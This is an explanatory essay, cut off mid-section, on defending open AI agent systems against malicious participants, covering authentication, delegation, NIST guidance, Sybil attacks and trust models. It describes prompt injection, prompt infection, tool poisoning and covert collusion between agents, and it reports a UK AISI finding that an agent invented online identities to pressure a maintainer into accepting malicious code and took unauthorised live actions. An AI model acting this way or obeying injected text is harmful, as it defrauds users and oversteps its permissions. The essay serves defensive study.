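# Protecting open agent systems against malicious participants, and what protection does to cooperation

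## Open systems, malicious participants and the decision to cooperate

An open agent system is one that agents of different owners can join and leave, with no single party controlling them all. An agent here is a program that acts with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It may look for goods, negotiate a price, store files or answer another agent's questions. Openness lets strangers trade and share work without first founding a joint organisation, but it also lets in participants who lie, steal or sabotage. Engineers can protect these systems with identity checks, reputation records and monitoring, among other mechanisms. Part of the burden of each mechanism falls on honest participants, so protection can make them more or less willing to cooperate.

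The problem predates today's language models. In *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Oey, Warnier and Brazier wrote about mobile agents, programs that travel from computer to computer to fetch data or buy services. They observed that the operators of a closed environment know all parties in advance and usually trust them, so security can stay implicit. Opening the system rules out this approach and, according to Bijani and Robertson (2012) in *A review of attacks and security approaches in open multi-agent systems*, many traditional security solutions.

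Many newer agents run a large language model in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Such agents often talk to each other in ordinary language, which makes them flexible and hard to police. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system together. Testing every agent before it enters would therefore not guarantee a safe system, even if somebody had the authority to do it.

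### Three degrees of openness

How much authority anyone has varies widely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. At a company's IT help desk, for example, one agent sorts incoming tickets, another resets passwords, and the company can change or switch off either. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as when a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. Walmart already uses agents for supplier negotiations, though the suppliers still negotiate through people. Open environments have no central authority.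 A personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, can check its owner in for a flight and deal with customer-service systems across the web, and nobody keeps a register of the parties it may meet.

The term "open agent system" covers this last tier and also federated systems that outsiders can join, such as online marketplaces. A system can easily move between tiers by accident. A company may believe that its customer-service agent talks only to people, but once a customer sends their own agent, the system contains a participant that the company does not govern.

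Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty in an open environment may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. Evidence from behaviour builds up only over many interactions, they argue, and a hostile party can manipulate it. An organisation that assumes this can limit its agent to narrow tasks and harmless actions, which makes the agent less useful, or it can give the agent broad powers and rely on shared infrastructure such as identity registries. Reid and colleagues judge this infrastructure largely immature.

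### Selfish, mistaken, malicious and taken-over agents

Harmful conduct has several causes, which call for different remedies. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service in which computers with different owners store each other's files. It sorts participants into three classes: altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even when this leaves them worse off; rational ones, which depart from it exactly when that increases their net benefit; and Byzantine ones, which may do anything. The Byzantine class includes misconfigured, compromised and malicious machines. Grouping them together suits a designer whose protocol must withstand them all, but it is too coarse for deciding which participants to punish, repair or exclude.

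A selfish agent breaks the rules when it gains by doing so. In the backup service, it would use space on other machines while secretly offering less of its own. A penalty larger than the gain should stop it.

A mistaken agent intends to keep its promises but fails. For example, two companies' agents may both use a field called "deadline" but interpret it differently. Penalties do little here, since the agent did not choose the error, and harsh ones may drive out an honest participant. Shared definitions and requests for clarification help more.

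A malicious agent deliberately harms or deceives others, and its owner may value the harm itself. Such an owner can accept a fine and attack anyway, so the defence has to limit what the agent can do or remove the agent.

A hijacked agent belongs to an honest principal but follows an attacker who has stolen its keys or planted instructions in its input. Its credentials are valid and its record is good, so it passes identity and reputation checks. Narrow permissions limit the damage until someone notices that its behavior has changed.

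Aiyer and colleagues describe this mismatch in technical terms. Byzantine fault tolerance, the family of protocols that keep working while some participants behave arbitrarily, requires an upper bound on the number of faulty participants. No such bound is credible where everyone could profit from cheating. Conversely, a single broken machine that does not respond to incentives may disrupt designs that assume only selfishness. The backup service tolerates both kinds of behavior, with at most (n − 2)/3 of its n machines Byzantine and all the others selfish, but it relies on a trusted authority to control who enters. Its designers explicitly excluded systems with open membership.

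The types are hard to tell apart from outside, because a missed delivery looks the same whether the agent misread a date or planned to defraud. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden adversary. Language-model agents playing the deceiver won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players. A party game is only a loose guide to commerce, where most counterparties haven't been assigned to deceive, but the result gives little reason to rely on an agent's own judgement of character.

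### The main attacks

Oey and colleagues describe five attacks on messages and the infrastructure that carries them. In impersonation, an attacker poses as another party to obtain its privileges. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker sits between two parties, poses to each as the other and reads everything they send. In a replay attack, the attacker resends a genuine old message unaltered, such as an order to transfer money. An attacker can also join the system and fill its lookup service, the directory of where agents are, with false entries, so that messages stop arriving. Finally, when an agent runs on somebody else's computer, a malicious host can read, alter or delete it.

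Agents built on language models can also be attacked through the text they read. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the agent should treat as data, such as a forum post. In a prompt infection, the instructions also make each agent pass them on to the next. An attacker can also poison a tool by planting instructions in its description or in the results it returns. Reid and colleagues report an assessment that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

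Other attacks need no technical intrusion. In deceptive bargaining, an agent misstates its position, for example by claiming payment for a job it never finished. In last-mile betrayal, an agent behaves well until the stakes are highest and then defects. In secret collusion, agents coordinate against others, possibly through messages hidden in innocent-looking text. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to gain influence.

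### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

Impersonation and tampering have well-understood remedies, which rest on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, expects an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find either an input that produces an output chosen in advance or two different inputs with the same output. Anyone who holds the hash of a contract can therefore detect a change to even one digit of it.

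A public-key pair consists of two mathematically linked keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To make a digital signature, an agent hashes its message and applies its private key to the hash. The recipient hashes the message it received and uses the sender's public key to check the signature against that hash. The check fails if someone altered the message in transit or signed it with a different key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the technique protects authenticity and integrity and prevents the signer from later denying the signature, but it does not provide confidentiality. Anyone who intercepts a signed message can read it unless the sender also encrypts it.

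The backup service of Aiyer and colleagues shows what signatures can and cannot prove. Suppose a machine signs a promise to store a file with a particular hash, and later answers a request for the file with a signed message containing the wrong data. Together, the two messages prove that the machine broke its promise, and any third party can check them. If the machine doesn't respond at all, the accuser has no such evidence, and outsiders cannot easily tell a justified complaint from a false one. Signatures alone also don't prevent replay, because a copied payment order still carries a valid signature. Systems therefore add a time or a single-use number to each message.

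### The prisoner's dilemma and three meanings of cooperation

Someone who correctly signs a promise may still profit from breaking it. Game theorists study that temptation with the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, two prisoners in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) offers a version closer to trade. Bill has a blue cap and prefers a red one, Rose has a red cap and prefers a blue one, and each must choose separately whether to hand over their cap.

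Bill and Rose each value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each ends with 2. If both keep them, each has 1. If Bill keeps his cap while Rose gives him hers, he has 3 and she has 0. Game theorists call these payoffs the reward R, the punishment P, the temptation T and the sucker's payoff S, and any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off by 1 if he keeps his cap, and the same holds for her. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would have had 2 each if both had handed over their caps.

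Both players here are selfish rather than malicious, so changing the payoffs can change what they do. A fine of more than 1 for keeping the cap would make handing it over the better choice.

Real participants can usually also stay away. In the optional version of the game, if either player opts out, both receive a payoff between P and R. Cheating is then no longer always the best reply, because staying out gives a higher payoff against a cheat. But if both stay out, neither gains by changing its choice alone. Fear of cheats can therefore leave a market empty even though every potential member would gain from honest trade.

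"Cooperation" can thus mean joining at all, contributing once inside, or accepting a stranger's request. The backup service, designed for settings such as a dormitory of 500 students, involves all three. A student decides whether to install the program, then whether to provide the promised disk space, and, in a looser system without assigned work, whether to store a file for a machine they have never dealt with. Aiyer and colleagues assume that selfish participants refuse to take part unless the long-term benefit exceeds what they give up, and the service stops if too many refuse. The same defence can encourage one kind of cooperation and discourage another. Requiring registration, for example, might put newcomers off while making existing members more willing to accept each other's requests, so evidence about one kind of cooperation can't be assumed to apply to another.

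### A rule for deciding

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the decision to trust as a bet. In his leading example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday. He needed £200,000 within half an hour because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment. The manager at Hambros arranged the money in minutes, with no contract. The manager stood to lose the whole sum if the shipowner defaulted, and to gain future business if the shipowner repaid.

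Coleman's rule is to place trust if P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, where P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, L the potential loss and G the potential gain. (His P is a probability and has nothing to do with the punishment payoff above.) People look for information, on his account, in order to move their estimate of that chance well clear of the point of indifference. The rule contains no term for what the information costs. Write q for the chance that the partner is honest, g for the gain, l for the loss and c for the cost of protection, and the extended rule is to cooperate if

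qg − (1 − q)l − c ≥ 0.

The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements. In each row screening costs 0.2 and a dishonest partner causes a loss of 4.

| Gain g | q without screening | Payoff without screening | q with screening | Payoff with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.0375 | 0.98 | −0.035 |

When 70% of partners are honest, an unprotected agent should not cooperate, because its expected payoff is −0.5. Screening raises that payoff to 0.3, so the agent starts to cooperate. When 95% of partners are honest, the same screening lowers the expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.70, and the agent still cooperates. For an agent with only 0.25 to gain, however, that 0.05 loss is enough to end cooperation, so a uniform defence most affects small transactions.

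Screening adds to the value of a deal only if it raises q by more than c / (g + l). If the gain g is 1, the loss l is 4 and c is 0.2, q has to rise by more than 0.04. When more than 96% of partners are already honest, q cannot rise that much, so even a perfect screen lowers the deal's value.

A defence can also reduce the loss, l. If spending limits cut l from 4 to 1 at the same cost of 0.2, the agent facing 70% honest partners expects 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2 and can cooperate without knowing more about them. The benefit shrinks if the limits also rule out the more valuable deals, because g then falls too.

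In practice, the cost c has to include the gains lost when a screen turns away honest partners (false positives), as well as fees and delay. Those lost gains are part of the screen's security tax, the loss of useful collaboration that a defence causes. The rule also assumes an agent that neither seeks nor avoids risk and has a sound estimate of q, but Coleman thought q was often the least known of the quantities, and a malicious partner works to corrupt the estimate. In last-mile betrayal, the partner builds up a good record on small deals, so that q looks highest just when l is largest. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes a similar tactic among people, in which recruiters for network marketing tell stories that make the cost of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit.

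Coleman's banker seems to have assumed that the voice on the telephone was the shipowner's. Everything he knew about the shipowner's honesty and means was useful only if that assumption was correct.

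## Authentication and delegated authority

When a shopping agent contacts an online merchant, the merchant has to find out which agent it is and whether a customer gave it permission to spend her money. Authentication means checking that a message comes from the holder of a given identity. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated agent may do. A merchant needs both, because an agent can prove its identity and still have no permission to buy anything.

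### Challenge, response and certificates

Anyone can copy a public key and present it, so the merchant needs evidence that the agent also holds the matching private key. Singh and Sycara describe the usual test in *Securing Multi Agent Societies*. The merchant sends the agent a random string s, called a challenge. The agent applies its private key D to s and returns the result, and the merchant applies the public key E to that result. If E(D(s)) = s, whoever answered holds the private key. The merchant chooses a new string every time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless.

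This simple form of the test has two weaknesses. The agent applies its key to any string it receives, and in Singh and Sycara's scheme it signs documents with the same operation, as D(hash(d)). A dishonest merchant can therefore send the hash of a contract as its "random" challenge and get back a valid signature on the contract. A man-in-the-middle attacker can also pass the merchant's challenge to the real agent and return the agent's answer as its own. Newer protocols prevent both attacks by having the agent sign a message that also includes the merchant's address and the purpose of the signature. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, include the site's address in the same way.

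After a successful test, the merchant still needs a certificate to learn whose key it has tested. In Singh and Sycara's design, an identity service inside the agent system issues this certificate, a signed document containing the agent's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number and a period of validity. The merchant checks the signature with the service's public key. It finds that key in another certificate, signed by a higher authority, and continues upwards until it reaches the root, an authority whose key it already trusts. An impostor can create a key pair and claim to be a well-known company's purchasing agent, but it can't get an honest and careful issuer to sign that claim.

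How much a certificate proves depends largely on what the issuer checks. Singh and Sycara's service guarantees an identity to any agent that doesn't ask for a particular name. Such a certificate shows little more than that the holder of the key is the same party as last time. If an agent doesn't supply a key pair, the service generates one, and whoever runs the service could then sign in the agent's name. In a dispute, the agent's owner could plausibly blame the service for the signature.

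### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy one printer for at most £120 by Friday. She could give the agent her password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this practice as common but bad, because the merchant can't tell the customer from the agent and nobody can establish afterwards which of them acted.

Alternatively, she can sign a delegation, a short document that contains the agent's public key, the merchant's name, the product, the price limit, the deadline and a serial number. The agent presents it along with its own certificate. The merchant can then make the following checks.

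| What the merchant checks | Attack that the check stops |
|---|---|
| The agent's certificate leads to a root that the merchant accepts | An impostor creates a key pair and claims somebody else's name |
| The certificate is in date and its issuer has not revoked it | A thief uses a key after its owner has reported the theft |
| The agent signs a fresh challenge that includes the merchant's address | An attacker copies the certificate, replays an old answer or relays one from another site |
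| The customer's signature on the delegation is valid | The agent invents a permission or raises its own price limit |
| The delegation contains this agent's public key | A different agent presents a stolen delegation |
| The order matches the merchant, product, price and deadline | The agent, or someone who controls it, orders something else |
| The serial number is new to the merchant | The agent uses one permission twice |
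| The agent's signature on the order is valid | Someone changes the delivery address in transit |

The signature on the delegation is useful only if the merchant knows that the signing key belongs to the customer. Otherwise an attacker could make up a customer and sign a delegation in her name. The merchant might have registered the key when the customer opened her account, or her bank might vouch for it.

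The serial number also has limits. If the delegation allowed the agent to buy from any shop, the agent could buy one printer from each, because the number would be new to every shop. To prevent this, either the customer has to name a single merchant, or somebody who sees all the purchases, such as the payment provider, has to keep the record.

The delegation mainly reduces the customer's possible loss, the l in the extended Coleman rule. A bad agent with her password can order anything her account allows, whereas one with only the delegation can waste at most £120. She can therefore reasonably give the task to an agent that she would not trust with her account. This helps cooperation without requiring her to know more about the agent's character.

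Longer chains of delegation are harder to manage. The shopping agent might pass the task to an office-equipment specialist, with a further signed delegation. The merchant then has to check every link and reject the order if any agent passed on more authority than it had received. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the software vendor Permit.io, calls single-step delegation comparatively manageable. For longer chains, NIST's August post points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the original permission along the chain and narrow it at each step.

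### What current agent standards check

No single standard covers the whole table. Several protocols each cover a part.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 and passed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents find and instruct each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its skills, its address and the kind of login it requires. The publisher can sign the card but doesn't have to. A valid signature stops an attacker from replacing the agent's address with the attacker's own. It doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed on the card, and the recipient still needs a reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a particular company.

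The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Its optional authorisation rules build on OAuth, the framework behind "allow this app to see your calendar" screens. The customer signs in with the service that holds her account and approves a list of permissions. The service gives the agent an access token, a string that grants those permissions for a limited time, and the agent never sees her password. MCP's rules require servers to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbid them to pass on the tokens they receive. A malicious tool that obtains a token therefore cannot use it to enter the customer's other accounts.

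Web Bot Auth addresses the simpler problem of showing a website which operator an automated visitor belongs to. Visitors usually identify themselves with a plain-text label that anyone can copy. With Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting, and adds an expiry time. A valid signature identifies the operator, but not which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025.

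Decentralised identifiers reduce dependence on a central register. Each one points to a document listing its owner's public keys, and owners can create some types without asking anybody. Verifiable credentials are signed statements about the owner of an identifier, for example that a company has a certain licence. The owner keeps the credential and shows it to whoever asks, and the recipient checks the issuer's signature. The World Wide Web Consortium has finished general standards for both. AGNTCY's *Identity*, the documentation of an open-source project for connecting agents, compares verifiable credentials with driving licences and applies them to agents, MCP servers and multi-agent systems.

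By late 2026, most of the cryptography was mature, but agents' use of it was still immature. shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity* cites an April 2026 Linux Foundation announcement that more than 150 organisations supported A2A. That number measures interest in the protocol, and many of these organisations may not sign their cards or check anyone else's. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that what organisations have built does not match what people expect from identity systems for agents.

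Specialists also disagree about whether the existing standards are the right foundation. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls traditional identity systems, including OAuth, "fundamentally inadequate" for agents that may exist only briefly and depend on one another, and proposes decentralised authentication. But NIST argued in its August post that many uses of agents fit the patterns people already use to delegate access to software. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a 2026 conference that the larger camp favoured gradual change, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The purchase example supports gradual change for simple cases, since every check in it uses long-established techniques, but it gives less support for tasks that pass through many agents with no previous contact.

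### What NIST asks for

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) opened NIST's project on the subject in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The August post draws on public comments on that paper and talks with companies. It describes the mistakes people currently make, most of which have to do with convenience.

Besides sharing passwords, people give agents long-lived keys and tokens. Many of these are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST asks for tokens that expire quickly, permit only a narrow set of actions and work only with the intended recipient. It also recommends tying a token to a private key, so that the agent must prove it holds the key each time it uses the token and a thief who copies only the token can't use it. NIST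 finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September 2026. These cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

The August post also warns about agents that run on a user's own computer under the user's account. Such an agent can do everything the user can, and its actions look like the user's in the records. NIST suggests confining it to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where it can run code without access to everything else. Narrow permissions help, but NIST does not treat them as sufficient, because even without an attacker, an agent trying to finish its task may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a credential that somebody forgot to delete.

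NIST expects that asking the user to approve each step will backfire if it is used heavily. Attackers already break into accounts by sending so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "approve". An agent that asks too often trains its user to do the same, so her approval proves very little. One alternative in the post is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task at the start.

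NIST's next post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, appeared on 27 October 2026 and sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for every agent to have its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when more is at stake. The system should separate what an agent may do from what the agent decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log the agent can't alter.

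NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with worked examples. Its case so far rests on long experience with identity systems and on the more than 600 comments it received. This is good evidence about which mistakes people make, but much weaker evidence about how far the recommended measures would reduce fraud among agents or how many honest users would give up on them.

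The project also began with a gap in its coverage of open systems. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project did not aim to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. NIST has since decided to study consumer uses as well as internal ones. In its August post, it concedes that consumer uses are harder because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. Work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user is at an early stage, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until secure methods are also easy to use.

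### Is a stranger's name worth knowing?

Kagal, Finin and Joshi (2002), in *On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that proof of identity is enough in a closed system but not in an open one, where an agent learns nothing useful from a stranger's name even if the stranger can prove it.

One proposal is for agents to decide whether to grant a request based on the requester's proven properties. An agent would establish its properties from its credentials, other agents' beliefs about it, and security policies, which are explicit rules about what evidence is enough for each request. For example, a merchant's policy might be to accept an order from any agent with a bank's signed guarantee of payment. The merchant would then not need the customer's name, which the customer might prefer to keep private.

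The extended Coleman rule supports Kagal and colleagues' argument when the merchant and customer first meet. An unfamiliar name doesn't change q, the merchant's estimate of the chance that the customer is honest. A bank guarantee changes l, because the merchant gets its money even if the customer cheats. The argument is weaker for repeated dealings, because a name can become informative once it has a history. Singh and Sycara wanted robust names so that agents could record each other's conduct and boycott offenders, and a court also needs to know whom to summon.

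A seller's agent can have a valid certificate, sign every message and still advertise a translation service it doesn't intend to provide. Singh and Sycara use this kind of false advertising to show what certificates don't prevent. Two agents with valid certificates can be sure of each other's identity and can keep outsiders from listening, but either may be lying to the other.

Proven properties are somewhat more useful here. A credential might show that the seller is a registered business or has insurance against claims, which makes fraud more costly for the seller or less harmful for the buyer. But these facts concern the seller's status and past, and no issuer can certify what the seller intends to do next. Other agents' beliefs about the seller may also help, although a dishonest seller's associates can vouch for it. Kagal and colleagues provide for rules about whose beliefs to accept,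 so somebody has to decide which agents are reliable.

*An honest agent with altered instructions.* The customer's shopping agent reads a product page that contains a prompt injection, an attacker's instruction to buy gift cards and send the codes to a stranger. The agent's certificate is still valid, and its properties are unchanged, since the customer is solvent and the bank guarantees the payment. Even hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software is running, would show the right program, because the attacker changed only what the program read. A merchant that checks names and one that checks properties would both accept the agent.

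The delegation blocks this order because it does not cover gift cards. It would not stop the agent from buying an overpriced printer for £119 if the hidden text recommended one and the merchant was part of the scheme. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority. According to Biometric Update, NIST's answer combines delegation and minimal permissions with access decisions that follow fixed rules outside the agent. Keeping these decisions outside the agent is important because a model that has just read the attacker's text is poorly placed to judge whether its own request is legitimate.

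Fixed rules help only as far as the customer has stated what she wants. A merchant can easily check "One printer, at most £120", but "Find something nice for my sister" gives both the agent and an attacker more freedom. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raised the same concern about agents that hold a valid passkey when nobody has verified the specific intent behind their actions. If the purchase goes wrong, the customer currently depends on credit card rules, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer who spoke at the same conference as Forrest.

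Kagal and colleagues were right that a name alone is a poor basis for dealing with a stranger, and checking the stranger's properties is better. But that check alone isn't enough in either test case. The lying seller's customer still needs a way to recover its money or avoid the seller next time, and the hijacked agent still needs narrow permissions.

### Agents without an issuer

Certificates and credentials help an agent only if the other party recognises the issuer. An honest agent without a recognised issuer looks the same as a dishonest one, and a strict merchant turns both away.

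Whether such strictness benefits a merchant depends on who holds the credential. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 100 agents approach a merchant, 90 of them honest, and that the merchant gains 1 from each honest deal and loses 4 on each dishonest one. If it serves them all, it earns 90 − 40 = 50. If it requires a credential that 60 of the honest agents and 4 of the dishonest ones hold, the share of honest partners rises from 90% to about 94%, but the merchant's total falls to 60 − 16 = 44, because it turns away 30 honest customers to avoid 6 dishonest ones. If it lost 8 on each dishonest deal, the same requirement would raise its total from 10 to 28. In both cases the 30 honest agents lose their purchase, and the merchant has no reason to take that loss into account.

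A wider supply of credentials would reduce the problem, and websites offer a precedent. Site owners generally had to buy certificates until 2015, when Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, began offering them for free. The process is automatic. Let's Encrypt asks the applicant to add a specific file to the website, or a specific entry to the domain's records, and issues the certificate once it detects the change. All the major browsers accept these certificates.

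No free, universal issuer of this kind exists for agents. One obstacle is that agents have no equivalent of a domain name, a unique public label whose control a machine can test in seconds. Another is that merchants and agent platforms don't share a list of accepted roots, as browsers largely do.

Companies can partly avoid the difficulty by using their own domains, which is how Web Bot Auth and signed A2A cards usually work. A personal assistant on somebody's laptop typically has no domain. Its owner can run it through a large platform and rely on the platform's name, but this gives the platform a say over who may take part. A free issuer would not solve everything either. Criminals easily get Let's Encrypt certificates for fraudulent websites, because the issuer checks who controls the domain, not whether they are honest.

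### Slow revocation

An issuer must also be able to revoke a credential, for instance after a theft. It can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones. Both methods work only if the party accepting the credential checks for revocation. Merchants often keep a copy of the list for some hours to save time, and a thief can use the stolen key until the copy expires. This delay adds to the time the owner takes to notice the theft, which no protocol can shorten. Revocation can't recall data that the thief has already copied.

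The Permit.io post describes a scenario from a US National Security Agency advisory in which a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker who later takes over the agent can use permissions that should have lapsed, and move from there to neighbouring agents.

Short-lived tokens are the usual defense against token theft, since a stolen token soon expires. But they make honest agents more dependent on the issuer. An agent whose tokens last ten minutes has to fetch 144 a day, and if the issuer fails for an hour, the agent will have no valid token for at least 50 minutes. With a token that lasts a day, the agent would probably not notice the failure, but a thief could use the token for up to a day. A merchant that checks permissions online has a similar choice when the checking service is down. It can refuse everyone, including regular customers, or accept everyone, possibly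 including attackers.

An agent can create its own decentralised identifier with almost no effort or expense, and nobody can refuse it one. This appears to get around the lack of an issuer, but it also lets an agent with a bad record discard its identifier and return with a new one.

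## Cheap identities and the distrust of newcomers

A party that can freely create identities can abuse them in two ways. In a Sybil attack, it poses as many participants at once, for instance to outvote the others or to hold every copy of a file that somebody wanted to spread over several machines. In whitewashing, it cheats under one identity, drops that identity along with its bad record, and returns under a new one. Allowing each party only one active identity would stop Sybil attacks but not whitewashing, because the party could still replace that identity with a new one.

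Whitewashing harms honest newcomers even when cheats are few. Suppose 95 honest agents and 5 cheats join a market, and each cheat uses 19 names over time. The cheats are only 5% of the agents but account for half of the new names. A buyer who gains 1 from an honest seller and loses 4 to a dishonest one should deal with a stranger only if the chance of honesty is at least 80%. Here the chance is 50%, so the buyer should refuse every new name, including the 95 honest ones.

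### Moltbook and the software maintainer

Identities were easy to create on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents. The cloud-security company Wiz examined the site's exposed database at the end of January 2026 and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The platform did not limit how many agents one person could register. It also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, according to Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026).

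The count doesn't prove that Moltbook suffered a Sybil attack of that size. An owner may run several agents openly, and a few owners with very many agents could account for most of the average. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* takes the figures as a sign of heavy centralisation behind the headline number. Agents on Moltbook vote on posts and build up a score called karma, so a reader who saw a thousand votes could not know whether the voting agents belonged to a thousand owners or a dozen.

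In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused. AISI had run cybersecurity challenges 122 times with several models, and in 10 of these runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, of which this case was the most serious. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters switched off, took the other two.

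The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and mentions no known harm. AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. One failed attempt can't show how often such pressure works. This one failed because the maintainer judged the code itself, regardless of how many people seemed to want it. Someone who reads every contribution can do that, but it is much harder for a marketplace that ranks thousands of sellers by their customers' votes.

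### Can participants count each other?

Moltbook could have asked an outside authority to check its users. John Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that the participants in a large system practically can't do without such an authority.

In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages on a shared network. Each honest participant presents one identity, and each faulty one presents as many as it can. The model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, that nobody can block the network, and that public-key cryptography works, so nobody can steal an identity. But two keys may belong to the same party.

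Two identities can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. For example, a participant could send each identity a random number y and ask for values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zero bits. The only known way to find such values is trial and error, so each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single calculation. A participant could also ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or to reply within a very short time.

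Douceur proved four limits on such tests.

A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. If a cheap laptop has to be able to solve the puzzle, somebody who rents 500 times its computing power can have 500 identities.

The tests also have to be given to all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and create any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and eventually catch an attacker who has deleted some. But a storage test works only if it fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

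Having participants vouch for each other doesn't solve the problem. Suppose participants accept any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who obtain ten accepted identities can then vouch for as many others as they like.

Finally, vouching fails if honest participants test newcomers at different times. If there are 100 honest participants, an attacker with the weakest permitted machine can present one identity to the first ten, another to the next ten, and so on. The attacker ends up with ten identities, each with the ten vouchers it needs.

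Without an authority, a system can rule out Sybil attacks only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Some systems can tolerate a limited attack, however. If a protocol works with up to a third of identities faulty, and each attacker can obtain ten identities, it can withstand attackers who make up a thirtieth of the parties.

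Douceur's result covers strangers on a network with no central authority, which is how Reid and colleagues define their open tier. It does not cover systems that have an authority, even if that authority is easy to overlook. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a shared storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. Its designers were implicitly relying on the organisation that hands out those addresses. A proposed privacy feature that let machines vary their addresses would have removed much of the protection this provided.

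### A market with free names

Whitewashing takes few resources because the cheat uses only one name at a time. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is possible despite it.

In their model, a large number M of players take part in each period. The system pairs them at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma once. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

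| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number join. The average stay is therefore 1/α periods, or ten periods if α = 0.1. A public record lists what each identifier did in every earlier meeting. But a player can take a new identifier for free, and others then can't distinguish that player from a real newcomer. With a small probability ε, a player who means to cooperate defects by accident, or the reverse. A few malicious players who enjoy others' losses would have much the same effect as these mistakes.

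If everyone cooperates all the time, the average payoff per period is 1. If everyone defects, it is 0.

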